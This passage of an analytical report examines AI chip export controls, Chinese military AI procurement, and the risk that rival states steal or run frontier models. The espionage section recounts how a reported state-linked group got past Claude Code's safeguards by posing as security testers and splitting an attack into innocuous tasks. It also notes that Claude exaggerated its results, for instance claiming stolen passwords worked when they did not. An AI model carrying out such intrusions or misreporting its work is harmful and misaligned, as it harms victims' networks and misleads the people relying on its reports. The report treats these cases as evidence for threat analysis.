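| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for advanced chips sent to countries of concern, with a role for Congress |
| SCALE Act | Tie the number of chips China may buy to what it can make itself |
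| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS restrict cloud access in the same way as exports |

In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days to block specific licences (Roll Call, 2026). By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had advanced it and the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill, according to the news site Forkast. The November rule has since done part of what the Remote Access Security Act was meant to do. But the rule works through controls on chips and leaves much of BIS's old view of cloud computing in place, so the act would still give the agency firmer authority over cloud services themselves.

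Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, arguing that it would make American companies less competitive. The White House also defended its power to decide which sales to allow. These objections are to the committee's remedies and mostly do not address its factual findings.

### Does selling help or hurt?

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese companies will keep using Nvidia's chips if they can buy them, which leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said shipments discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Sales also bring in money that American companies can spend on research.

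Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called Sacks's idea a "fantasy". He said in testimony quoted by The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. The critics mainly argue that China has engineers, data and electricity, but too few good chips.

Beijing's import limits support part of each argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing prefers to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, even though Nvidia's are better. That suggests Chinese officials agree with Sacks that imports would hurt domestic chipmakers. But they can also refuse the chips and so prevent the dependence he is counting on. They could allow in just enough chips to relieve a shortage, then block further imports once Huawei can meet the demand.

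The main disagreement is over whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If all 879,868 approved chips arrived and displaced the 200,000 advanced chips that US officials said Huawei could make at most in 2025, China would still gain nearly 680,000 chips. So in the short run, the critics are right about any large sale that Beijing allows.

Sacks's argument depends on exports reducing Chinese chip production in the long run. Suppose China received all the approved chips, that they displaced no Chinese chips at first, and that competition from them then left China's annual output 100,000 chips lower than it would have been. The lost output would take almost nine years to equal the imports, which would be obsolete by then. If the shortfall instead grew by another 100,000 chips each year, the total loss would exceed the imports in the fourth year. Nobody has published a measurement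 of this effect. The SCALE Act would remove the need to guess its size, because it would allow large sales only where China could already make chips at scale, and where imports are therefore more likely to replace Chinese chips.

The research argument is easier to test. Sales to China pay for extra American research only if Nvidia could not have used the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for someone else. In November Kress said the new rules would not hurt Nvidia's overall revenue because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips. She was reassuring investors, but if she was right, Nvidia's research budget doesn't currently depend on China.

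The most useful evidence on the dependence argument would be Huawei's order book and its suppliers' investment plans before and after imports resume. If Huawei still sells everything it can make and its suppliers keep building factories at the same rate, American chips are adding to China's supply. Falling orders or cancelled factories would support Sacks. A chip factory takes years to plan and build. The H20 ban lasted three months and the H200 shipments not much longer, so neither was long enough to show which is happening.

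## Tracing transferred technology to military and espionage use

Pottinger warned that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, which is a claim about what happens after the chips arrive. To show that a transfer helped a country's armed forces, an analyst has to establish five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

| Link | Evidence that can support it | Where public cases usually stop |
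|---|---|---|
| Technology acquired | Court records, serial numbers, licence records, company logs | At the last known middleman |
| Military user identified | Tenders, contract awards, authors' affiliations on papers | At a university or company that also does civilian work |
| System built | Test results, source code, detailed papers | At a patent or prototype that no outsider has examined |
| System fielded | Sightings with ordinary units, training reports, wreckage, real intrusions | At a parade or an air show |
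| Advantage gained | Results in exercises or combat, compared with units that lack the system | Before this link, for nearly all AI systems |

Few public cases connect even the first two links for the same item. Prosecutors allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had military ties, and C4ADS found restricted chips at universities that work with the defence industry, but neither traces a chip to a weapon. Military tenders, by contrast, name the user but not where the supplier would get the chips.

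An analyst can estimate the probability of each link, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply. Suppose that a tender leads to a delivery 70 percent of the time, half of the delivered products work, units adopt 30 percent of those, and half of the adopted products make a real difference:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 5%

A single tender is weak evidence of a military gain, but thousands of them are much stronger evidence that some gain exists. If only 1 percent of 9,000 tenders produced a useful system, the buyer would have 90 of them, although nobody could tell which from the tenders.

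### What tenders, patents and papers can prove

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its smaller tenders online. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024 for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They used keywords and a language model to find the documents, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves.

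The PLA asked for software to control more than 80 aircraft or drones at once, recognise submarines by their sound and work out satellites' orbits. One unit wanted a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Most tenders had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They acknowledge that the tenders don't show whether any proposal worked or whether the PLA adopted it.

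This sample probably over-represents small, experimental jobs, because it leaves out classified purchases and the PLA seems to publish tenders partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. The study doesn't cite individual tenders, because they are sensitive and no longer online, which makes its quotations hard for outsiders to check.

A contract award is better evidence than a tender because it names a supplier, though it doesn't prove that the supplier delivered anything. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. These went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led, so the many newer suppliers seem to have mostly minor roles.

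Some tenders specify American technology by name. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using DeepSeek and Qwen models. In July 2024, a unit seeking to rent supercomputer time required the supplier to be able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Many other tenders required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they can't establish from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips.

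An October 2025 Reuters review of papers, patents and tenders had similar limits. It covered hundreds of documents (The Decoder), but only about a dozen of that year's tenders mentioned DeepSeek (Taiwan News). Reuters found that the PLA and its affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips, but couldn't tell whether the chips had reached China before the export controls or whether all the products in the documents existed (TechCentral). It also found demand for Huawei's chips, but could not verify all the tenders collected by the Jamestown Foundation (Taipei Times, 2025).

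Later accounts often omit these caveats. Taiwan News wrote that China "has been using" DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, a stronger claim than patents and a dozen tenders can support.

An analyst can learn more from papers, because researchers usually describe something they have built. In July 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista 2026) reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. According to MyJoyOnline's copy of the story, military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, often small and specialised, for defence work. A paper of this kind can establish the first three links at once. But armies fund much research that never leaves the laboratory, and a patent may cover an invention that nobody has made.

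A military's use of a model also doesn't show that the company behind it willingly helped. A State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to IBTimes UK. Tenders can't establish that DeepSeek was willing, because it publishes its weights and a PLA unit can download them without asking.

The evidence of contact between the military and Zhipu is more direct. People linked to a military cyber-intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the summary of the November joint House report in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). Nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

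That summary's headline says the military "uses" AI in cyber drills, but the procurement records described in the summary show the military seeking servers that could run such models for a command system. The summary also mentions cyber ranges (practice networks for hackers) with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. McFaul and Bresnick had already quoted both phrases from a March 2025 tender by a unit in Anhui province, so the two accounts may rest on the same document.

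### From prototype to fielded system

The Department of Defense's latest publicly available annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), mostly covers 2024. It describes the AI features that Chinese companies advertised at that year's Zhuhai air show as either "aspirational" or "modest". Unmanned systems that supposedly used AI to navigate and coordinate generally still needed people to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

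The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China's military as formidable, so this unflattering assessment deserves extra weight, but it is about two years old. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets at a parade in September 2025. The parade showed that the hardware existed, but spectators could not test the software.

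*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between plans and practice. It reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and news media between January 2024 and July 2025. It found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many articles on the use of AI in education and simulated training. It found only conceptual discussion, and no concrete applications, of AI for faster battlefield decisions and cooperation between drones.

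The PLA may keep its successes secret, so the lack of reported successes is only moderate evidence that it has none. Chinese military authors complain about a shortage of data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. More chips would do little to fix the shortage of data or the commanders' lack of understanding. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best data comes from using the systems in exercises or combat, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

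Evidence of an advantage has to come from performance. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, draws on accounts of encounters with Chinese forces from naval, air force and army personnel of countries including Japan, India and the Philippines. Such witnesses can judge how well a crew handles its ship, but they can't easily tell whether software advised the captain. Even good evidence about performance may therefore not reveal how much AI contributed.

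A Chinese analyst assessing the United States would find it much easier to establish who the military user is and whether the technology has been fielded. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced a platform offering commercial AI models to millions of its personnel, starting with Google's, as DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reports. But whether the platform gives the US military an advantage is as hard to measure as it is in China's case.

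### The main uses and their computing needs

Military uses differ enormously in how much computing they need. For a language model, a rough estimate is

chips = tokens per second × 2 × weights used per token ÷ useful operations per second per chip

An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The estimates below assume that it achieves 30 percent of that rate when reading text and 10 percent when writing, and that the model uses 32 billion weights per token. They illustrate scale and are not measurements of what the PLA has.

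| Use | Example | Rough need for running it | Benefit of having the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and targeting | Recognising vehicles in a drone's camera images | One small chip per drone, with less than a thousandth of an H100's speed | Low |
| Intelligence analysis | Reading 10 billion tokens of text a day | 13 H100s | Moderate |
| Command support | Comparing plans at 500 headquarters | 4,000 H100s, at eight for each headquarters | Moderate to high |
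| Weapons design | Simulating airflow or radar reflections | Anything from one server to a supercomputer | Low to moderate |
| Cyber operations | Running 1,000 AI agents that search for ways into networks | 16 H100s | High |

A drone that identifies targets by itself needs a light, low-power chip. An H100 can draw 700 watts, far too much for a small drone. Engineers train the recognition software on data-centre chips, but a small network needs few of them. Controls on the most powerful chips therefore barely affect this use. Finding ships across an ocean takes more computing because the system has to combine satellite images, radar and radio signals, but it can do that on the ground.

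Intelligence work involves a lot of routine reading. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, extract key facts, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Video would need far more computing than the text in the table. Similar tools can read foreign news and write propaganda. Chinese military researchers have complained that the PLA had too few people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to make convincing foreign content, according to an earlier Pentagon report quoted by DefenseScoop.

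The PLA has its own reason to want software that advises commanders. Wang and colleagues explain that PLA writers use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Software might compensate for some of these weaknesses, but an officer who can't judge a situation may not notice when the software gets it wrong.

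Weapons designers often need simulations that use 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about 30 times more slowly than 8-bit ones. The number of AI chips a laboratory has is therefore a poor measure of its capacity for such work. In July 2025, a PLA tender requested a server with H20 chips for a simulation that McFaul and Bresnick think could be useful for modelling weapons. But the H20 is more than 60 times slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic. It would be an odd choice for precise physics, so the buyer may have intended to run an AI model.

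In cyber operations, a better model can find flaws that a weaker one misses, and hackers can start using it at once, without building a vehicle around it or training thousands of soldiers. Cyber operations are also the area where public evidence traces transferred technology closest to its final use.

### AI-assisted espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September and said a small number of the attacks succeeded.

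The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. At its busiest it made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

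Outside experts questioned the evidence and its importance. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could check against their own systems. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the attackers' mostly open-source tools. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

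The 80 to 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret. A model can carry out nine steps in ten while a person makes the choices that determine whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming that passwords worked when they did not.

Hacktron's researchers have since broken into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. A small team can evidently achieve a lot this way, which makes the technical part of the account easier to believe. But their success is not evidence for or against Chinese state involvement in the 2025 campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group "with high confidence" without publishing the evidence, and China denied involvement.

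If Anthropic's account is right, this case establishes the first four links, because the group used the technology against real targets. It also goes beyond the activity the Pentagon described for 2024, when hackers linked to the Chinese state used AI to help with reconnaissance, deceptive messages and individual commands. The remaining question is whether the group could have got into the same networks without Claude.

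In a newer case involving military researchers, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Claude coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and drafted specifications for defence against torpedoes. The article also mentions 151 million training queries by Alibaba, the same number as in Anthropic's September 2026 report, so the whole account probably comes from Anthropic. The tools are evidence that somebody built the software, but not that the PLA has deployed it.

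### Would China have had the capability anyway?

A transfer helps a military only to the extent that the technology lets it do more than it could have done with the best alternative available at the time. For China, that alternative is usually a Chinese chip, an older Nvidia chip or an open-weight model.

| Case | What came from the United States | Best alternative | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|
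| ChatBIT, 2024 | Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 13B | Chinese open models of similar size | Small |
| Tender for sixteen H100s, 2025 | The chips, if anyone delivered them | Huawei's chips or older Nvidia ones | Some time and convenience |
| Military models trained on American answers, by 2026 | Text from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Text from open-weight models | Unknown |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Access to Claude | An open-weight model on the group's own servers | Probably real, but of unknown size |

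ChatBIT was a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Its six developers included researchers from two institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, according to Taipei Times (2024). They used Llama 2, but comparable Chinese models were already free to download, so they could probably have built much the same tool without it.

The sixteen H100s would also have been replaceable. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two H100s. Sixteen could run several copies or train the model further, but a laboratory could do the same work with a larger number of weaker chips, though this would take more engineering.

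The operators in the espionage case used Claude even though Anthropic could monitor them and close their accounts, and they could have run an open-weight model privately instead. Presumably they found Claude enough better or easier to use to justify the risk of exposure. The alternatives have improved since then. If GLM 5.3 matches Anthropic's best restricted model, as the practitioner on ai.rud.is believes, a group starting today would gain much less from using Claude.

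The alternatives may also contain foreign technology. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the H100 tender was probably the model that DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama. According to the Department of Defense, Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan after the export controls took effect. Huawei's later 910C chips use two dies each, so that is enough for about a million chips, five times the most that US officials thought Huawei could make in 2025. An analyst who treats every Huawei chip as domestic will underestimate how much China's military gained from abroad.

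The test also applies to China's total chip supply. To run the intelligence and command systems in the table above and a million cyber agents, the PLA would need about 20,000 H100s, or 1.1 percent of the 1.86 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025. Without any smuggled chips, the share would still be only 1.7 percent, and Beijing could give the military priority in using the remaining chips.

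This arithmetic supports Huang's argument that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips "in order to build their military". He also said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons. The tenders show that some units want the chips anyway, but not that they need them.

McFaul and Bresnick reply that the PLA depends on models trained by commercial laboratories. To their knowledge, companies rather than the government build China's most capable models. Once a laboratory has trained a model on its own chips, the PLA can run copies on far fewer, so counting only the military's own chips leaves out those used for training. According to the Department of Defense, DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. PLA units now request DeepSeek's models by name.

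Mass deployment could also make the military's share of China's AI chip supply much larger. Ten million agents would need about 160,000 H100s, or 9 percent of that supply. If the model used ten times as many weights per token, they would need 1.6 million, or 86 percent. No public evidence suggests that the PLA runs agents on anything like this scale, and there appears to be no public estimate of how many AI chips it has.

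Both arguments can be right about different uses. Suppose chip restrictions delay China's best models by six months. A team that needs three years to build a drone targeting system would lose little time, because it can develop the system with an older model and install the newer one near the end. A hacking unit could use the better model as soon as it was available, so it would lose the full six months. The military case for restricting China's computing power is therefore strongest for cyber operations and weakest for drones.

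## How the threat differs among rival states

American agencies usually treat China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as technology adversaries. Only China clearly has the chips to use a stolen model on a large scale, but the others could still do serious harm with a few copies. The ratings below are rough judgements as of December 2026.

| | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
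| Ability to steal | Very high | High | Moderate | High, especially by deceiving staff |
| Ability to use a stolen model | High | Limited | Low, and reduced by war | Low, but enough for hacking teams |
| Need for one | Moderate | High | High | High for hacking and fraud |
| Recorded conduct | Distillation, chip smuggling and trade secret theft, mostly by companies and individuals | American AI modules in drones and missiles | Alleged theft of chip secrets and academic data | Cryptocurrency theft and remote workers with false identities |

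There is no public case of any of the four stealing a frontier model's weights, so the first row is based on their hackers' other operations.

### Ability to steal

In its annual threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. It described Russia as a persistent, advanced threat and North Korea's cyber programme as "sophisticated and agile". Iran ranked lower. Its hackers had succeeded against poorly defended targets but struggled to respond to Israeli cyberattacks during the 12-day war of 2025.

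These judgements concern networks in general. The assessment's section on AI doesn't mention stolen weights or distillation, so it is an inference that a state able to break into a ministry could also steal a model. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies understate cyber risks. If so, the ratings may be too low, though their order could still be right.

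European governments name the same four states but worry about them differently. The American agencies note that most European countries regard Russia as their greatest adversary. Intelligence services in the Netherlands, where ASML is based, have for several years called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described China as a highly sophisticated and capable attacker in its 2025 annual review. These views are compatible because the state most likely to attack a country may not be the one most likely to take its technology.

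### What a stolen model needs to run

A server with eight H200s can just hold a trillion one-byte weights, which leaves 128 of its 1,128 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on. In an efficient design, each token of that text takes up roughly 70 kilobytes:

128 GB ÷ 70 KB ≈ 1.8 million tokens

One server could therefore run about 18 agents at once, each with 100,000 tokens of context, the length of a short novel. Storing each weight in half a byte would reduce accuracy somewhat but leave enough memory for about 90 agents. At $30,000 each, the server's eight chips would cost $240,000, which any government can afford.

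With one-byte weights, running 1,000 such agents would take 56 separate servers (448 chips), or eight servers (64 chips) if the operator linked them closely enough to share one copy of the weights. Sixteen H100s could do the arithmetic for 1,000 agents, but they would have memory for only about 4,000 tokens per agent, too few for a long break-in.

| Use | H200s needed | Who could probably manage it |
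|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws, planning a theft, writing fake job applications, advising weapons designers | 8 to 64 | All four |
| Running 1,000 hacking agents on long tasks | 64 to 448 | China and Russia; harder for Iran and North Korea |
| Retraining all the weights on the state's own data | At least 120 | China and Russia; harder for Iran and North Korea |
| Answering a million people at once | About 16,000 | China; Russia's capacity is unclear |
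| Training a successor at the frontier | Tens of thousands or more | China |

The retraining figure assumes a common method that needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight. It covers only the memory, and a long training run would need more chips to finish in a reasonable time.

The public figures for Russia are old and far smaller than China's 1.86 million H100-equivalents. The internet company Yandex said in 2021 that its three largest supercomputers contained 3,776 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Together these chips have enough memory for more than 200 copies of the model, but each is only about a third as fast as an H100. No comparable count is available for Iran or North Korea. Russia, Iran or North Korea could also rent chips abroad under a false name, and those chips would barely show up in a count of chips inside the country.

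Russia, Iran and North Korea have no leading laboratory, so a stolen model would give them its full advantage over the open models they can already use. China would gain less from each copy, because its companies may have better models than any they have released, but it could run far more copies. A laboratory worried about one devastating cyberattack should therefore take the three poorer states almost as seriously as China, while one worried about an economic or military rival should focus on China.

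### Russia: modules in the wreckage

The evidence about Russia is unusual because it comes from weapons used in combat. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used Nvidia's Jetson Orin chips to find and select targets by itself, according to OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). A Jetson is a small computer for robots and cameras. In August 2026 the same intelligence service found one in a new cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, which "may" use AI, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026).

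Nvidia confirmed to the *New York Times* that the modules photographed in recovered drones were Jetson Orins, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). Ukraine has an interest in such findings because it is fighting Russia and wants tighter sanctions, but a manufacturer has no reason to invent them. Jackson also found nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in Ukraine's public database. The entries cover several types of drone and one missile, but they don't show how many weapons contain the parts.

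On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had sent it towards the station, but an AI system reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target on the final stretch, according to The Insider. The drone failed to get around a building and missed. The case is good evidence that Russia has fielded autonomous targeting, but not that the targeting works well.

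The Jetson Orin modules in Russian drones run a small vision network, which doesn't require a stolen frontier model. Each module has at most 64 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model with a trillion weights. Better security at American laboratories would not have kept these modules out of the drones.

About $17.6 million worth of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong sellers between August and December 2023, according to a Reuters report that Jackson cites, which used customs records from C4ADS. That would buy fewer than 600 H200s, but many thousands of Jetsons. TechSpot gives roughly the same sum for all of 2023 and attributes it to American investigators, so readers could mistake the two figures for separate findings. TechSpot also reports that smugglers relabel the modules as consumer gadgets and send small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore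 and Turkey. A lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also names the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as places where exporters first send such goods.

Shilov (2026) points out in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that the modules are hard to keep out of Russia because controls on AI chips cover powerful accelerators and not small computers that run AI locally. Most sales to Russia are illegal or need a licence, whatever the chip's speed. But a dealer in a third country can buy a Jetson as an ordinary product, and the breach happens only when somebody sends it on to Russia.

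Public evidence of Russian spying on AI companies is much thinner. In November 2026 American prosecutors charged a Russian man with watching and collecting information about employees of a Silicon Valley defence company (Quinn, 2026, *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*). An intelligence service might do this before recruiting or threatening someone, but the charge doesn't establish that Russia obtained any technology.

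### Iran: two indictments and a war

In the most relevant Iranian case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged three engineers in California, two of them sisters who had worked at Google, with stealing trade secrets about processor security and cryptography. It alleges that they moved files to each other's work devices and to Iran. L'Orient Today reported that it was unclear who in Iran received the files and that the engineers' companies dealt with processors for mobile computers. These are not the chips that train large models. A threat model should leave both the recipient and the use blank, as in the Alfozan case.

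In August 2026 prosecutors also charged 17 Iranians over a campaign by the Mabna Institute, which allegedly stole 31.5 terabytes of academic data and broke into email accounts at American agencies and companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign*). Prosecutors had already given the same figure in March 2018, when they charged nine Iranians linked to the institute, so the new indictment is weak evidence of what Iran can do today. Even the old theft shows that Iranian hackers could move far more data than a terabyte of weights. Reaching the weights would be harder than moving them, because a laboratory protects its weights better than university libraries protect their papers.

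American agencies judge that a campaign led by the United States, which began at the end of February 2026, has reduced Iran's ability to project power. The campaign may also have made Iran's hackers more willing to take risks. On 11 March a group linked to Iran said it had wiped 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data, though it had reason to exaggerate. A state at war may prefer destroying a laboratory's systems to copying its model, so a threat model for Iran should cover sabotage as well as theft.

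### North Korea: thieves who can pay

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes the preparation, based on the company's own report:

1. In June, an employee on the team that builds Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the episode exposed who worked on the team.
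2. In September, an engineer looking for a new job interviewed with a company that didn't exist, met its supposed chief executive by video, and downloaded malicious code.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later they began withdrawing money, and they continued for nearly four hours.

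The FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" for the $6 billion theft from Binance, but gave no likelihood (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea denies it. The FBI published the addresses that received the money, which helps exchanges block the funds but doesn't let outsiders check who controls the addresses. The hackers also destroyed many of their traces. The attribution is credible mainly because of the record of thefts linked to North Korea. The analysis company Chainalysis links suspected North Korean hackers to more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 to 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

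The method should worry AI laboratories. Binance was expecting such attacks and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Yet the hackers controlled the right engineers' systems for nine days, almost long enough to copy a terabyte of model weights at 10 megabits a second. The comparison isn't exact, because thieves can move cryptocurrency with a few short commands, while any limits the laboratory puts on outgoing data would also apply to stolen weights.

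North Koreans also get inside companies by being hired. The American agencies say that workers with false credentials take remote jobs at companies that don't know who they are, and that this access threatens even well-defended targets. Most of these workers are after wages, but in June 2025 American prosecutors said that a participant in one such scheme had gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. That is the closest public case to North Korean theft of AI technology, though the files were technical data, not model weights.

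A lack of money probably isn't what keeps North Korea from using a large model. Binance said it had frozen about $2.85 billion, which leaves about $3.45 billion. One percent of that would buy the chips for more than 140 eight-chip servers. North Korea won't receive the full sum, because its hackers quickly pass stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, as one researcher told Greig. Even so, it could afford 16,000 chips. But it would have to smuggle in 2,000 servers and supply them with about 20 megawatts of reliable power, not counting cooling. A few servers would be far easier to hide and run.

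North Korea may not need to steal a model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the jobs. For this kind of fraud, a paid account or an open-weight model is nearly as useful as stolen weights. Stolen weights would matter more for finding software flaws, because the best model has the largest advantage there and its developer might notice such requests if they were made through an account.

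### Transfers between the rivals

Russian drones combine technology from several countries. The V2U contains a minicomputer that the Chinese company Leetop built around an Nvidia module. Jackson calls the minicomputer the A203 and TechSpot calls it the A603, a discrepancy that matters for tracing the order. Ukraine also found a Chinese camera in the jet-powered Geran-4. The MS001 is an upgrade of Iran's Shahed with a Jetson Orin, according to a Ukrainian general's post summarised by Tom's Hardware. Iran at first denied sending drones to Russia, then admitted in November 2022 that it had supplied a small number before the invasion.

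These parts don't prove that Beijing approved anything. Leetop sells computers that any robotics company could use, and a trader may have bought them without naming the customer. Reuters made a more direct allegation in September 2024. Citing documents and two European intelligence sources, it reported that a Russian state arms maker had developed and tested a long-range attack drone in China with the help of Chinese specialists. China's foreign ministry said that China strictly controlled drone exports and that it was not aware of any such project, which is not a denial that one existed. The documents make the report stronger than a rumour, but they are evidence about the companies involved, not about whether Beijing approved the work.

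Transfers of Chinese models to Russia are much easier to establish, because they are lawful and the recipients announce them. Yandex and T-Bank, a Russian bank, have both said that they built language models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. This reduces Russia's need to steal models. China has less reason to export AI chips, since it is short of good ones and each one it exports leaves it with less computing power at home. There appears to be no public evidence of large chip deliveries to Russia.

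The American agencies conclude that Chinese exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, help to sustain Russia's arms production. They also warn that the phrase "adversary alignment" overstates how closely the four states cooperate, because most of their dealings are between two countries at a time and limited by conflicting interests. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that whatever China steals will reach North Korea. Model weights are a partial exception, because copying them takes almost no effort and China could share them with a single decision. But China would have good reasons to refuse, since each additional holder could leak the model or use it against Chinese networks, and the victim would learn of the theft if the transfer were discovered.

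### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials have their own threat model, in which the United States is the adversary. Lu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Gerut that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export control measures".

Beijing fears that American chips contain hidden back doors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Washington had just agreed to let the company sell to China again. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for chips that can report their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or remote off switches, and no public evidence contradicts this. A location check required by American law would not be secret, but to Beijing the chip would still appear to be under a foreign government's control.

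The suspicion dates back at least to documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which newspapers published in 2013 and 2014. They described the agency breaking into Huawei's networks and intercepting shipments of American networking equipment to add surveillance tools. Because this evidence comes from the agency's own files, it is stronger than any evidence of a back door in an AI chip. It concerns other equipment from more than a decade ago, so it supports testing the chips but doesn't show that anyone has tampered with them.

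Beijing's accusations deserve the same scrutiny as Washington's. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had attacked the centre that keeps the country's official time, starting with staff members' foreign-made phones. The ministry claimed to have "irrefutable evidence" but didn't publish enough for outsiders to confirm who was responsible.

China restricts what leaves the country, too. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them. RAND recommends travel rules for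 laboratories facing state spies, and Beijing's advice applies a similar precaution nationally. The advice could backfire, because a Chinese researcher working in America may be less willing to go home if that means losing the freedom to leave again.

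## How the threat differs among partner states

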